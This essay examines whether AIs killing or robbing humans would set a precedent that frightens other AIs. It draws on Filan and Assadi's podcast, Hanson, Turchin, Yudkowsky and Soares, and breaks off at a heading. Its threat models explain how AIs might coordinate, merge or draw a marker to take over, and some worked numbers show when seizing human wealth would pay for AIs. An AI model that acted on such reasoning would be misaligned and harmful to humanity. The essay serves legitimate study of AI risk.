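# Would killing humans set a precedent for how AIs treat each other?

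## What it means for the killing of humans to be a precedent

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed many things that might stop AIs much more capable than people from killing everyone. Most concern what the AIs value or how humans could control them, but one concerns how the AIs would deal with each other. If AIs killed the humans, weaker or older AIs might conclude that they could be killed next, and the prospect of the resulting trouble might give the more capable AIs a selfish reason not to kill humans. The killing would then be a precedent, meaning a past act that changes what others expect, or feel free to do, in later cases they consider similar.

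Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast, worked through a concrete case with Guive Assadi, who blogs about AI and works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. It is some time around 2100. AIs do all the useful work, while humans own land and companies and live on the income. The AIs come in three grades: the A AIs are the weakest, the B AIs are better, and the C AIs are better still. Suppose the C AIs consider killing the humans and taking what they own, and the humans could not stop them. An A AI watches. It has a job today, but some later model will do that job better, and from then on the A AI will live on its savings, which is how the humans live now. Does it have reason to fear for itself? (Fear needs no feeling here. It means expecting a higher chance of being killed, and acting on that.)

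Assadi thinks that killing humans would set a precedent for how AIs treat each other. The economist Robin Hanson roughly agrees. The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes him comparing humans' position to that of someone choosing a country to retire in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs that kill humans to a farmer who takes a hen's eggs and whom nobody calls a thief. Both sides are arguing about transfer, meaning whether killing humans would raise the expected chance that some AIs later kill others.

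### What the case assumes

The AIs in question are indifferent to humans. An AI that was fond of humans would spare them regardless of precedent, and one that hated them might kill them and accept the consequences. Assadi conceded to Filan that property rights would not protect humans from an AI that saw them as President Andrew Jackson saw American Indians. An indifferent AI could still be strongly tempted to turn on humans. The stock example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which Assadi says in *The case for AI property rights* would happily own everything in the world. It holds back only if working, investing and buying paperclips looks like a better bet than revolution.

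There are also several AIs with separate interests. A thousand copies of one system may all want the same thing, so counting programs is a poor test of this. *If Anyone Builds It* treats any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI. That seems the right way to count here, because what matters is whether anyone who sees the killing could lose by what the killers do next.

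Finally, more AIs are on the way. If the A AIs expected to keep their place forever, they would learn little from the fate of a group that had lost its place. Steady technical progress is the obvious reason to expect displacement, though Assadi suggests that shifting demand could also cause it, since an AI suited to this decade's fashions may be useless in the next.

Another assumption of the case is that the humans would lose. Real humans might do a lot of damage before losing, as insurgents often do, and AIs might spare them for that reason alone. But that damage would come from the fight itself, so AIs would have to weigh it even if nobody drew a lesson from the outcome.

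Killing humans would set no precedent if a single AI controlled everything and needed nothing from anyone, because it would have no other AIs to alarm. Assadi agrees that where only one agent matters, there are no coordination problems for property rights to solve. The usual account of how this might happen is a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software so quickly that the first system to get going leaves everyone else behind. Assadi gives that a 5 to 10 percent chance. *If Anyone Builds It* says it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge, and adds two other ways it could happen. Several AIs might jointly build one successor to represent their combined goals, or they might fuse their minds to avoid losses from competing. Assadi accepts that AIs that coordinated perfectly without fusing would have no use for property rights either. The two sides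 therefore agree about what follows if the AIs act as one agent, but disagree about how likely that is.

The exception covers fewer cases than it seems to. A C AI could be by far the strongest and still rely on A and B AIs for some of its work, in which case it loses something by alarming them. And if AIs that intend to merge kill the humans while they are still bargaining over terms, each of them sees how the others treat a party with no leverage.

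### Three ways an act can work as a precedent

Killing humans could be a precedent in the sense that it gives other AIs evidence about the killers. Similarly, a woman who sees her date snap at a waiter learns something about how he treats people who can do nothing for him, even though he has no quarrel with her and she is not a waiter. How much she learns depends on how other people in their town behave. If everyone there is rude to waiters, including the kindest husbands, she learns almost nothing.

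The same reasoning applies to the A AI. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the C AIs are ruthless, meaning they would kill anyone too weak to resist and so would certainly kill the humans, and a 90 percent chance that they are of a safer type that would never harm a fellow AI. If only one in five of the safer types would kill humans, then seeing the humans die raises the A AI's estimate that the C AIs are ruthless from 10 percent to about 36 percent. If nine in ten would, the estimate rises only to about 11 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how many of the safer types would kill humans. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect believe that nearly any indifferent AI would, however well it treated its peers, in which case the A AI would learn very little from the killing about how the C AIs treat other AIs.

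When the killing sets a precedent by serving as evidence, it is evidence about the killers. The A AI expects worse from the C AIs that killed the humans, or from AIs built like them, but has no new reason to distrust the B AIs, who stood by. Assadi's historical example is of this kind. He argues that when the United States broke its agreements with the Cherokees, tribes further west learned not to trust the United States.

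Killing humans could set a precedent by changing the **focal point**, meaning the behaviour each AI expects from the others. People waiting for a bus form a queue, and each keeps to it because the others do. One morning a man walks to the front and nobody objects. The next morning everyone pushes to get on. They push because they have learned that people no longer keep to the queue and that anyone who does will miss the bus, not because they have learned that their neighbours are wicked.

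A focal point is an option that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to pick it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates the underlying problem with two people who want to have dinner together and don't care which of two restaurants they go to. If they met at Luigi's last time, that is a reason to go there again, even though it is no better than the other restaurant. Law can also create a focal point. The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* describes a talk in which the law professor Richard McAdams suggested that a one-way sign could work without any penalty. Drivers want to avoid a collision, and the sign settles which way each expects the other to come. McAdams and Nadler's *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (2008) calls such expectations self-fulfilling.

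A shared rule against killing or robbing the members of some group can work the same way, with members keeping it because they expect others to. We can call this a protective rule. The philosopher David Hume explained property as a convention that leaves each person in peaceful possession of what he has, and that each person keeps on the supposition that others will too. The economist Robert Sugden described a simple version, in which whoever already holds a thing fights to keep it and everyone else gives way. As long as a challenger can expect to lose more than he wins by fighting, nobody gains by being the only one to break the convention. None of this requires affection, which is why Assadi thinks the security of property could bind AIs that care nothing for humans.

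When a focal point collapses, AIs other than the original killers become more dangerous too. Filan worried that each AI might have only a 0.5 percent chance of ever seizing human property, but that once one had done it, the rest would have less reason to hold back. With a hundred such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is about 39 percent. Transfer in this form means that the A AI has more to fear from everybody, including AIs that took no part in the killing and whose characters it has no new reason to doubt.

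Whether killing humans sets a precedent depends on what the rule was. If the AIs had only expected one another to leave AIs alone, then killing humans breaks no expectation and the queue remains in place. Assadi lists property rights held only by AIs among the rival focal points he has to rule out.

The killing of humans could be a precedent in the sense that later killers could cite it as an argument for their own killing. Suppose a residents' committee lets one household put up a shed that breaks the rules. A year later, a neighbour asks for a shed too and points to the first one. The committee may find it awkward to refuse, even if it thinks the first decision was a mistake.

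This sense of precedent is the closest to the legal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, institutions often treat an earlier decision as binding whether or not they now think it correct, whereas individuals mostly feel free to reconsider. Among AIs, transfer would mean that a later killer finds allies, or at least tolerance, more easily. For example, some future D AIs might want to remove the A AIs and need the B AIs not to intervene. The D AIs could remind the B AIs that they accepted the removal of one group of idle owners, and ask how this group is different.

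How useful it is to cite the killing of humans as a precedent depends on whether the AIs have to persuade one another before they act. An AI strong enough to kill on its own needs no arguments, and a precedent won't persuade AIs that don't mind being inconsistent. Citing one probably helps most in the sort of future that Hanson and Assadi describe, where AIs hold property under a common law and have to defend changes to that law.

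These effects can occur separately. If every A AI already knew exactly what the C AIs were like, the killing of the humans would give the A AIs no new evidence about the C AIs, but it might still wreck the queue.

### Which cases count as similar

All three effects depend on what an observer takes the killing to be an example of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a lawsuit. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that turned out to contain a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could be read as applying to manufacturers of beverages, of consumables, of articles for human use, or of anything that could injure someone if carelessly made. Each description covers more manufacturers than the one before, and the facts of the case fit all of them.

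An observer's reference class for an act is the set of cases the observer groups it with. An observer could class the killing of humans as the killing of humans specifically, of biological creatures, of owners who do no work, or of anyone too weak to fight back. An A AI that uses either of the first two classes has no reason to worry, because it belongs to neither. If it uses either of the last two, it can expect to fall into that class eventually and be killed too.

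Judges use the reasoning in an earlier judgment to decide how broadly it applies. A later court may still "distinguish" the earlier case by adopting a narrower rule that also fits the old result. AIs could similarly announce that they killed the humans for being both idle and human, so idle AIs are not at risk, but the idle AIs might not believe them.

Their confidence should depend partly on what kind of boundary the announcement draws. A fixed line is one that no protected member can later fall outside, as in a club for people born in a certain village before 1950. A movable line depends on a matter of degree, so members can end up on the wrong side of it, as in a relay team that keeps its four fastest runners. The human-AI line, used as a boundary for who is protected, is fixed if it goes by origin, since an AI will never turn out to have been born human. A line drawn by usefulness or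 power is movable. Assadi has a movable line in mind when he warns against a norm that "the useless ones can be liquidated", while the hen in the barn suggests a fixed one.

### Killing and expropriation

Much of this literature is about property. Assadi wants AIs to have the right to earn wages and own assets. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AIs to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs have more to gain from trade than from war. All three hope that these rights will keep humans alive. But conclusions about expropriation, which means taking all or most of a group's property by force or by changing the law, do not necessarily apply to killing the group.

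If AIs kill every human, no human heir remains, so extermination is also total expropriation. Any reason the AIs have to avoid expropriating a whole group is therefore a reason to avoid wiping it out, provided the group owns enough for other owners to notice. This argument would not protect humans who had already sold or lost everything. It also would not protect a single murder victim whose estate passed to her children in the ordinary way, because property rights would remain intact.

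The reverse inference, from AIs breaking the rules of property to AIs killing humans, is much weaker, because AIs could rob humans and leave them alive. Assadi told Filan that after the Mongols conquered China, they planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until the nobleman Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Once AIs had taken the land and the companies, they would gain few further resources by killing the former owners, since, as Assadi points out, human bodies contain a tiny share of the matter that humans control. Killing them would make the AIs more secure, however, and Filan thinks that would be the main motive for early AIs, since living humans might interfere with them or build rivals.

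For an AI, however, losing property may be closer to dying than it is for a person. If an AI owns the computers it runs on and someone takes them, it stops running unless somebody hosts it elsewhere. The thief would also have a motive to leave it switched off because, as Filan observed, strong AIs could kill weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same machines. An A AI that put itself in the same reference class as the humans could therefore see even a nonlethal seizure of the humans' assets as a threat to its life.

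## The case that other AIs would see themselves as next

Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer, and Hanson wanted to know how uploads and ordinary people could live together peacefully. He asked readers to suppose that short people rose up one night and killed all the tall people. They could probably do it if they organised, but they would know that blond people might be killed the following week, and nobody could say where the killing would end.

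Suppose a mob sets out to kill tall people, and a short blond man joins in. He is still short, so he isn't one of the people the mob set out to kill. But he is in danger because everybody has now seen a crowd agree on a victim and get away with it.

Hanson returned to the argument in 2009, after commenters on his blog kept raising the extermination of humans by robots. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* he asked why we do not kill retirees, who do no work and own a good deal. Part of his answer is that killing them would be hard to organise, so they must own enough to make it worthwhile. He adds that a second round would be easier to organise than the first, which would give each person more reason to fear being next. Anyone who foresees this counts it against the first round. Retirees also differ from the tall people in that most of us expect to become one. A killer can therefore become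 a victim either because the crowd chooses a new group that includes him or because he eventually retires.

Hanson also argued that victims who are mixed into society hear about the plot early, hit back at the plotters and suggest someone else to rob instead. Their deaths would also upset the people who deal with them or care about them. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart. Much of this would do little to protect humans from far more capable AIs, because humans might never hear of the plot and indifferent AIs would not miss them. The fear of further rounds still applies, because it doesn't depend on caring about the victims.

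Hanson concluded that robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans than we have to exterminate everyone over 100, provided they gain power gradually and peacefully and respect the law at each step. This must be the law that humans use among themselves and that also keeps the peace between robots. His earlier comparison with choosing a country to retire in also depends on shared law. A pensioner abroad has few skills to sell and needs the locals to respect his savings, though they need not share his tastes. He is safest if the locals rely on the same courts he does, because they could wreck a separate court for foreigners without losing anything themselves.

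### How law could restrain a majority

If there is no law and no agent is stronger than all the others combined, the strongest alliance takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. Everyone loses something in the fighting, including the current winners. Agents can escape this through law. Each member of a large group commits to side with whoever is attacked, so an agent that could easily rob its neighbour would have to fight everyone else as well.

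The obvious danger is that the group will make an exception to its rules. For example, nine tenths of a town could agree to rob the other tenth and then go back to obeying the law. One obstacle, which doesn't depend on kindness, is that somebody has to propose the robbery. Until a majority has joined, the rest of the town will punish anyone they catch plotting, and perhaps also anyone who heard of the plot and kept quiet. The plotters need many recruits, and each one makes a leak more likely.

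The other obstacle is that if the plot succeeds, the winners will belong to a smaller town that is known to rob minorities. That precedent can act as a focal point. When someone next proposes a victim, people will expect their neighbours to join in, which gives them a reason to join in too. Some of the people the first plot needs can foresee this, and know they may be in the next tenth to be robbed. Even if 30 percent of the town are certain they will always be among the robbers, the plotters still have to find another 21 percent among people who are less sure.

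If this is how law holds, human safety depends more on the number of independent powerful agents than on how weak humans are. Three AIs that together held half the world's power could agree privately to kill humans, while a million AIs of middling power would have to recruit each other more or less in the open. Humans might be equally helpless in both worlds but much safer in the second, unless the AIs all saw an obvious place for the killing to stop, such as the line between humans and AIs.

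Human societies don't clearly show how strong these obstacles are. Nobody organises a majority to rob left-handed people, but hardly anyone wants to, so that example doesn't test the obstacles. The treatment of criminals and hated minorities would be a better test. Majorities often treat these groups terribly, though perhaps less terribly than they would without any law.

The reasoning also has a gap. An AI that might be the next victim is not necessarily worse off on average, because it might instead be one of the robbers. Imagine ten equally strong AIs that each own 9 percent of the world's wealth, while humans own the remaining 10 percent. The AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, so each now owns 10 percent. A year later, they choose one of the ten by lot, and the other nine kill it and divide its property. Each AI had a one in ten chance of losing 10 points and a nine in ten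 chance of gaining about 1.1, so its average change was zero. An AI that cares only about its expected number of paperclips would not mind entering that lottery.

The prospect of being next deters such an AI only if the robbing is wasteful or if some AIs are more likely to be robbed than others. The weakest AIs probably would be most at risk. But then the strongest would expect to gain overall, so fear for themselves would not restrain them. They would hold back only if they worried about how the weaker AIs would respond or about damage to the economy they all share.

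### The messages to future AIs

Turchin (2021) put the argument to AIs directly in *Message to Any Future AI*, which gives around 40 reasons why an AI should not exterminate humans, most of them deliberately long shots. One reason is that the AI may someday want to make deals with another AI, either an alien one or one built by a human laboratory in another country. The other AI might trust it less after learning that it had killed its makers. Turchin thinks an AI could keep humans alive and well on about a millionth of its resources, so even a small risk of losing a partner would be reason enough to do so.

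In this version of the argument, killing humans is evidence about the AI that did it. This version applies more widely than Hanson's because it does not require a society of AIs already living under one law. It could apply even to an AI with no rivals on Earth, since that AI might expect to meet one eventually.

But Turchin is asking AIs to imitate benevolence, whatever they really want. If they all did so, an observer could learn little from an AI sparing its humans, but could still learn something from an AI killing them. Likewise, an employer learns more from a job candidate arriving late for an interview than from one arriving on time, because nearly everyone is punctual. A killing would stand out only if most AIs spared the species that built them. Turchin hopes his text will help make sparing humans the norm, because each AI that reads it will know that the others have read it too,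 but he estimates that publishing it improves humanity's chances by only something on the order of 1 percent.

### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Guive Assadi gives the fullest version of the argument, which he bases on property. Alaska's wealth, excluding what the federal government owns, is roughly $1 trillion. Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not take it. Doing so would be illegal, but 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and they would win a war. Assadi grants that other Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the reason, but he thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and the economy would suffer badly.

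One harm is that each owner fears for his own property. Another is that people who expect to lose what they make will work and invest less, which leaves less to buy, even for an owner who feels perfectly safe. This second harm closes part of the gap in the lottery example, because it gives the strongest AI a reason to care about the fears of the weakest, provided it wants things that the weaker AIs help to produce.

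Assadi uses Russia to show how large the harm can be. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. The civil war at the time must account for some of this. But the Bolsheviks also took almost everybody's property, so a factory owner in Moscow did not have to infer from the fate of some other group that his factory was in danger. Seizing Alaska, by contrast, would dispossess fewer than one American in 400. The Russian case is good evidence that general insecurity is ruinous, but it offers little evidence about whether robbing one small, well-defined group would make everyone else insecure.

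Assadi also argues that AIs would not have to inherit respect for property from human nature. Hunter-gatherers commonly expect a successful hunter to hand over his kill. If he refuses, the others mock him, then shun him, and sometimes murder him. Humans lived this way for most of their history, so secure property probably does not rest on an instinct. This supports Assadi's view that it rests on coordination, but it also suggests that groups can coordinate on quite different rules about who keeps what.

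The AIs would have reason not to seize the humans' wealth if doing so would destroy more wealth than the humans own. If the ten AIs seize the humans' 10 percent, each AI's share of the world's wealth rises from 9 percent to 10. But if the seizure also makes the world more than 10 percent poorer, each ends up with less than it had. If humans own only 1 percent, a loss of slightly more than 1 percent is enough. In Alaska's case, the gain is about $3,000 for each American, which even a mild recession could wipe out.

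The same calculation is much worse for humans if they own most of the wealth. Suppose humans own 90 percent and each of the ten AIs owns 1 percent. Even if seizing the humans' share destroyed 80 percent of all wealth, the AIs could split the rest equally and each have twice what it started with. Fear of damaging the economy therefore protects humans less the more they own, and least if AIs become strong enough to win while humans still own nearly everything. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning higher wages and investing them. His argument works better if this happens before AIs are able to seize the rest.

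### Filan's objection to the Alaska case

Filan thinks humans in 2100 would be unlike Alaskans in the ways that matter. Alaskans do useful work, so other Americans lose something if Alaskans stop investing. They also own guns and would fight back. They are much like other Americans, too. Filan said he was in more or less the same position as an Alaskan, so a threat to them would feel like a threat to him. Humans who produce nothing would give far more capable AIs none of these reasons to leave them alone.

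Assadi's partial answer about the fighting was that the losing side can still do damage. On the other points, he replied that the weaker AIs are the ones who matter here, because once the A AIs were obsolete, they would be living under a norm they had helped to set up. Filan accepted that this was plausible if AI progress continued. Even if the C AIs see nothing of themselves in a human landlord, the A AIs might, so Filan's objection about likeness needs changing.

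Some AIs might be so capable that they never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that these made up 60 percent of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40 percent. Assadi suggested that if the strong AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might go on general strike, or at least stop working for the same wages. The second response is more convincing because a strike takes organisation, whereas a worker who thinks his employer may one day seize his savings can ask for more money alone.

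Filan replied that the strong AIs could replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the victims might wreck their computers first. He also said that small, cheap AIs may always be better suited to some simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the strong AIs would have to build replacements for the ones they killed. Neither knew how hard it will be to break a computer in 2100. If it is hard, and one kind of AI does every job best, the strongest AIs have little to fear from anybody.

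Assadi said during the conversation that he was offering Alaska as a hypothetical, not as evidence. The example helps show that law, force and affection may not fully explain why a majority leaves a minority alone. It cannot show that fear of precedent would be enough to protect a minority without them, because Alaskans have some of each.

### Three rival focal points

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour. Assadi allows that humans may do no work at all, so in his version their protection has to come from what AIs would lose by abandoning the existing property system. He accepts that this works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different system. He considers three alternative systems.

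In the first, a single AI owns everything. This could follow from a software intelligence explosion, whose likelihood Assadi estimates using a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. In the model, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, and fizzles out if efficiency less than doubles. Assadi thinks the recent record alone would make the two outcomes about equally likely. But he puts the chance of an explosion far below 50 percent, because AI developers were also adding chips and data throughout that period, and neither could grow much during a sudden explosion.

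In the second, property belongs only to AIs that are better than humans at coordinating. Assadi doubts that greater intelligence would make bargaining easy. Even rational parties may be unable to prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, or to bind themselves to keep a promise. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

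A milder worry is that AIs might coordinate imperfectly among themselves and still leave humans out, as humans leave out animals. Assadi answers that Amazon does not rob the man selling ice cream on the beach, who probably could not understand its contracts. But police and courts protect the ice-cream seller, and they are run by people much like him. The example shows that a working legal system can protect unsophisticated people, but not that AIs would keep such a system working for humans.

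In the third alternative, every AI keeps its property and only humans lose theirs. Assadi sees no particular reason for AIs to divide the world this way when many of them will be working in mixed groups of AIs and humans. He thinks the division would become tempting if humans denied AIs any rights, because those AIs would have no stake in the existing system. This alternative is the most serious challenge to his argument because it lets AIs keep everything they value about secure property, whereas the first two require AIs to be unusually dominant or unusually good at making agreements. The examples of Alaska and the Bolsheviks don't answer it, since the robbers in those cases had no such boundary to stop at.

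Filan pointed out that humans already face a similar choice. Humans kill pigs, and some humans expect AIs to become much more powerful than people. If fear of precedent worked as Assadi says, those humans should worry that killing pigs will encourage AIs to kill them. Assadi replied that pigs do not take part in any mutual rule against killing. He also said that most people have never thought about future AIs, while AIs will know that more AIs are coming. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general public, but that most still eat meat. If so, fear of precedent has had little effect even on people who know the argument. But they may think AIs will not care how humans treated pigs, in which case their diet is weak evidence of how AIs that have to live with one another would behave.

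Assadi does not think property rights would make humans safe. He told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as extinction might be 5 to 10 percent if people took his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, Hanson's and Assadi's versions come to roughly this:

1. There will be several AIs with separate interests, and even the strongest will gain from dealing with the others. *Disputed: Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might merge or jointly build a single successor.*
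2. These AIs will have a protective rule against killing and robbing, which each keeps because it expects the others to. *Opponents can accept this, as long as the rule covers only AIs.*
3. When AIs become able to kill the humans, the rule will cover humans too. *Denied by those who expect AIs to leave humans out from the start.*
4. If some AIs kill the humans, weaker AIs will think it more likely that other AIs will later kill them. *This is transfer, and it is the premise that Yudkowsky and Soares most clearly deny. Filan doubts that it holds for AIs that are still doing useful work.*
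5. The alarm among weaker AIs will cost the killers more than they gain from the humans' property and from no longer having humans in the way. *Filan doubts this, since strong AIs might be able to replace the weaker ones with copies of themselves.*
6. The AIs able to kill the humans will see all this in advance, and none of them will do it anyway. *Filan doubts the second half, because it takes only one reckless AI to break the rule.*
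7. So AIs that care nothing for humans will leave them alive.

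## The case that humans would count as a separate category

Yudkowsky and Soares deny premise 4, that killing humans would make weaker AIs fear other AIs. They think AIs could follow strict rules among themselves and leave humans out, as people do with animals. If you saw the farmer in *If Anyone Builds It* take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would still lend him your tools.

Taking the eggs sets no precedent in any of the senses described earlier. It is no evidence about the farmer's honesty, because honest farmers take eggs as readily as dishonest ones. It doesn't change what his neighbours expect of each other, since nobody expected him to leave the eggs alone. A burglar could not defend himself in court by pointing out that the farmer had taken a hen's eggs, or even that he had later killed her.

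Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how AIs might reach such an arrangement. Two AIs agree on what each of them owns, and agree not to touch the other's things without negotiating first. They don't need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who are not much of a threat. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the alternative a "joint hallucination", in which everyone pretends that slow and stupid primates control nearly everything.

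This bargain is a better explanation than the hen example of why the killers might keep the trust of other AIs. Unlike a thief who takes things without his partners' consent, AIs that openly agreed to divide up human property would be deceiving nobody they cared about, and each would see the others keep a deal. If the C AIs gave the A AIs a share, the A AIs might even feel safer, because they would know they were parties to the bargain.

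Appeals to future AIs run into the same difficulty. A 2023 letter much like Turchin's warned a superintelligence that seizing human possessions could make other AIs trust it less. One reader replied in the voice of an AI that wants only squiggles, a stand-in for any goal unrelated to people. This AI questioned why others would trust it less, even if it traded with them instead of merging its goals with theirs. They presumably wouldn't care about humans either. They would want to know whether it kept its promises to AIs, and its treatment of humans would be evidence of that only if they thought it saw humans and AIs as similar.

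Human societies already treat animals as a separate category. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the law protects animals only where human values or tastes call for it, as with pets and some ecosystems, and that nobody respected the property rights of dodos. Banks and courts work well in countries that kill billions of chickens. People who campaign against cruelty to pigs do so because they care about pigs, and hardly ever because they fear that they will be slaughtered next.

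But the farmer owns the hen, and the law settled long ago that eggs belong to the hen's owner. If he took eggs from his neighbour's barn, everyone would call him a thief, though the hen would lose just as much. In the case that Filan and Assadi discussed, the humans of 2100 are owners under the same law as the AIs. AIs pay them rent, and their savings are listed in the same register as an A AI's. The hen example shows that a society can permanently leave a group out of its rules without trouble, but not that it can throw out a group it used to include without frightening the remaining members.

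### A city run by mice

Another example in *If Anyone Builds It* does start with the weaker group as owners. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose founding law gives most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice also make all the big decisions, perhaps by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power. They can't say when the change would come or what sort of government would follow, but they don't need to know either to see that the arrangement is unstable.

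The prediction is surely right, and it answers part of the objection about the barn. A mouse gains little from being the legal owner if it cannot tell whether anyone respects its ownership.

The humans in this city probably wouldn't need a revolution to take it from the mice. Whoever reads the board would decide for himself what the mice meant, and whoever manages their buildings would set his own fee. After twenty years the mice might own the city only on paper, and no human landlord would ever have had cause for alarm. AIs could do much the same to human owners through small print, lobbying and very persuasive advertising. Humans who had lost everything this way would have no property left whose seizure could worry other owners. If AIs then killed them, other AIs could draw a lesson only from the killing itself.

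Human owners would be harder to cheat than mice because they can read at least some of the accounts, complain, sue, and hire one AI to check on another. Assadi hopes this kind of ordinary legal protection would survive, but it would have to last a long time, with humans falling further behind the AIs every year.

The human residents also have no reason to think they will ever be in the mice's position. If every generation in the city had to give up its jobs to a quicker one and then live on rent, a resident might take more interest in what had happened to the mice, who also lived on rent. He might still dismiss it if he was sure everybody would keep treating mice and people differently.

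### Force and a marker

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote *The Problem* to introduce AI as an extinction threat. A reader commenting on it suggested that a group needs enough force and a marker to rob outsiders without wrecking its own law. A marker is a feature that lets members act together against outsiders without turning on each other. The commenter thought the difference between AIs and humans was a clear marker, and noted that American slavery had lasted for generations alongside secure property for whites.

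Hanson's mob, which killed the tall people, had no boundary at which its members could trust the killing to stop. If everyone had been confident of such a boundary, the people inside it would have had no reason to prepare for another round. Likewise, if all the AIs were confident that the killing would stop with humans, a rule protecting only AIs could be as secure as one protecting everybody, and the AIs would also have the humans' property.

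An AI could have real doubts about the marker's reliability and still support robbing humans, if the humans were rich enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, take the ten AIs from earlier, which each go from 9 percent of the world's wealth to 10 by seizing the humans' share. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the marker then fails and every AI loses half of what it has in the fighting. Each AI expects to end up with 10 − 5*q*, which is more than its current 9 if *q* is below 20 percent. If humans owned only 1 percent, each AI would start with 9.9, and *q* would have to be below 2 percent.

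Another participant in the discussion replied that it isn't so simple to say who can team up against whom. Germans fought Englishmen who were barely different from them, and each side looked for allies among peoples it had less in common with. Being alike does not make two groups allies, but AIs could endanger humans without being allies. Germany and England could fight each other while both went on eating beef, since neither wanted cattle as allies. Humans would gain from a conflict among AIs only if one side wanted them as allies. An AI might want rich landlords because they could help pay for the war, although it might prefer to take their money.

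The same participant compared AIs to lawyers and accountants. Millions of them could in theory write a contract that left everyone else with nothing, but in practice they settle for some protection from competition and good fees, which are much safer and easier to arrange. Someone objected that the comparison would be less comforting if lawyers greatly outnumbered everyone else, thought faster and had military supremacy. That objection seems right. Lawyers have a marker, because it is easy to find out who holds a licence, but they lack the force, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a group with both would behave.

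The participant who defended the property system accepted that AIs might end up with one that treated humans like farm animals, but thought it would be hard to get there in small steps from the present system. The participant also thought a property system would more likely admit as many holders as possible, as Bitcoin does. The comparison with Bitcoin is weak because a new holder is useful to the others for what he brings to trade, whereas AIs could take the humans' assets and trade with each other. The point about small steps is better. AIs would inherit rules that already covered humans, unlike the two bargainers in *If Anyone Builds It*, who draw up rules on an empty planet. One of the AIs would therefore have to propose the change. But the city of mice suggests that AIs might not need an open proposal to take the property.

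### Are animals a fair comparison?

The hen, the mice and the dodos support Yudkowsky and Soares only if humans would be to AIs roughly what animals are to us. When Filan suggested to Assadi that this was the right comparison, Assadi asked why people do not trade with animals. His explanation, which he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, is that animals can't understand an offer. If ants could follow instructions and grasp the idea of a wage, people could pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Assadi thought even mosquitoes, if they could understand the offer, might agree to leave us alone in return for fake blood. A dog can learn perhaps 50 or 100 words, which is too few for a contract. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so Assadi thinks this obstacle would not stop AIs from trading with us.

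This explains well why nobody employs ants, but it applies less well to humans who have no work to sell, which is the situation Assadi describes. An AI that wanted their land would not need them to understand an offer, just as the farmer does not need the hen's consent. Understanding offers matters mainly because it is how humans became owners. Unlike a hen, a creature that can read a lease and notice when someone breaks it can belong to a legal system.

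Filan wasn't sure that humans would still qualify. He imagined advanced AIs complaining that humans had nothing better than joint-stock companies, couldn't understand what had replaced those companies, and were tiresome to talk to. Assadi replied that Amazon leaves an ice-cream seller alone, and that taking part in the kind of commerce he understands is enough for the seller to keep his stall. Similarly, humans could own land and shares without understanding everything else that AIs did. Assadi added that both parties would have to start out in the same system of property rights.

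Filan then raised the rule against killing, which is simpler than property. Many animals, including pigs, seem to grasp that they don't want to be killed, but people kill them anyway. Understanding a rule is therefore not enough to be protected by it.

Assadi applied his point that animals do not keep the rule themselves to harmless animals too. Wild hogs and cattle sometimes kill people. Chickens don't, but he attributed that to their weakness and said that chickens the size of dinosaurs certainly would. He was also not at all optimistic about humans in a world where they regularly killed AIs.

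His point about chickens could also apply to humans. If chickens get no credit for being harmless because they are too weak to do harm, the C AIs could say the same of humans in 2100. They could also say it of the A AIs, and this might alarm the A AIs. Humans would do better if AIs gave them credit for behaving well when they could still have done serious damage. But during that same period, people delete and retrain AI systems whenever they like, and later AIs might count some of that as killing.

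Filan objected that Assadi's argument never required pigs to earn their protection. He is right that people could worry about the example they set for AIs regardless of how the pigs behaved. But reciprocity still affects what other AIs would learn from a killing. If AIs have a rule of leaving alone anyone who leaves them alone, killing a dangerous hog doesn't break it, but killing a peaceful human does, which gives any AI that relies on the rule a reason to worry.

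We cannot tell from human behaviour whether we would honour such a rule with animals, because no animals have ever kept one. Filan asked whether people would break such a rule if animals had kept it. Assadi said he had no idea, but thought it much more plausible that a lot of people would be vegetarian.

### What meat-eating shows

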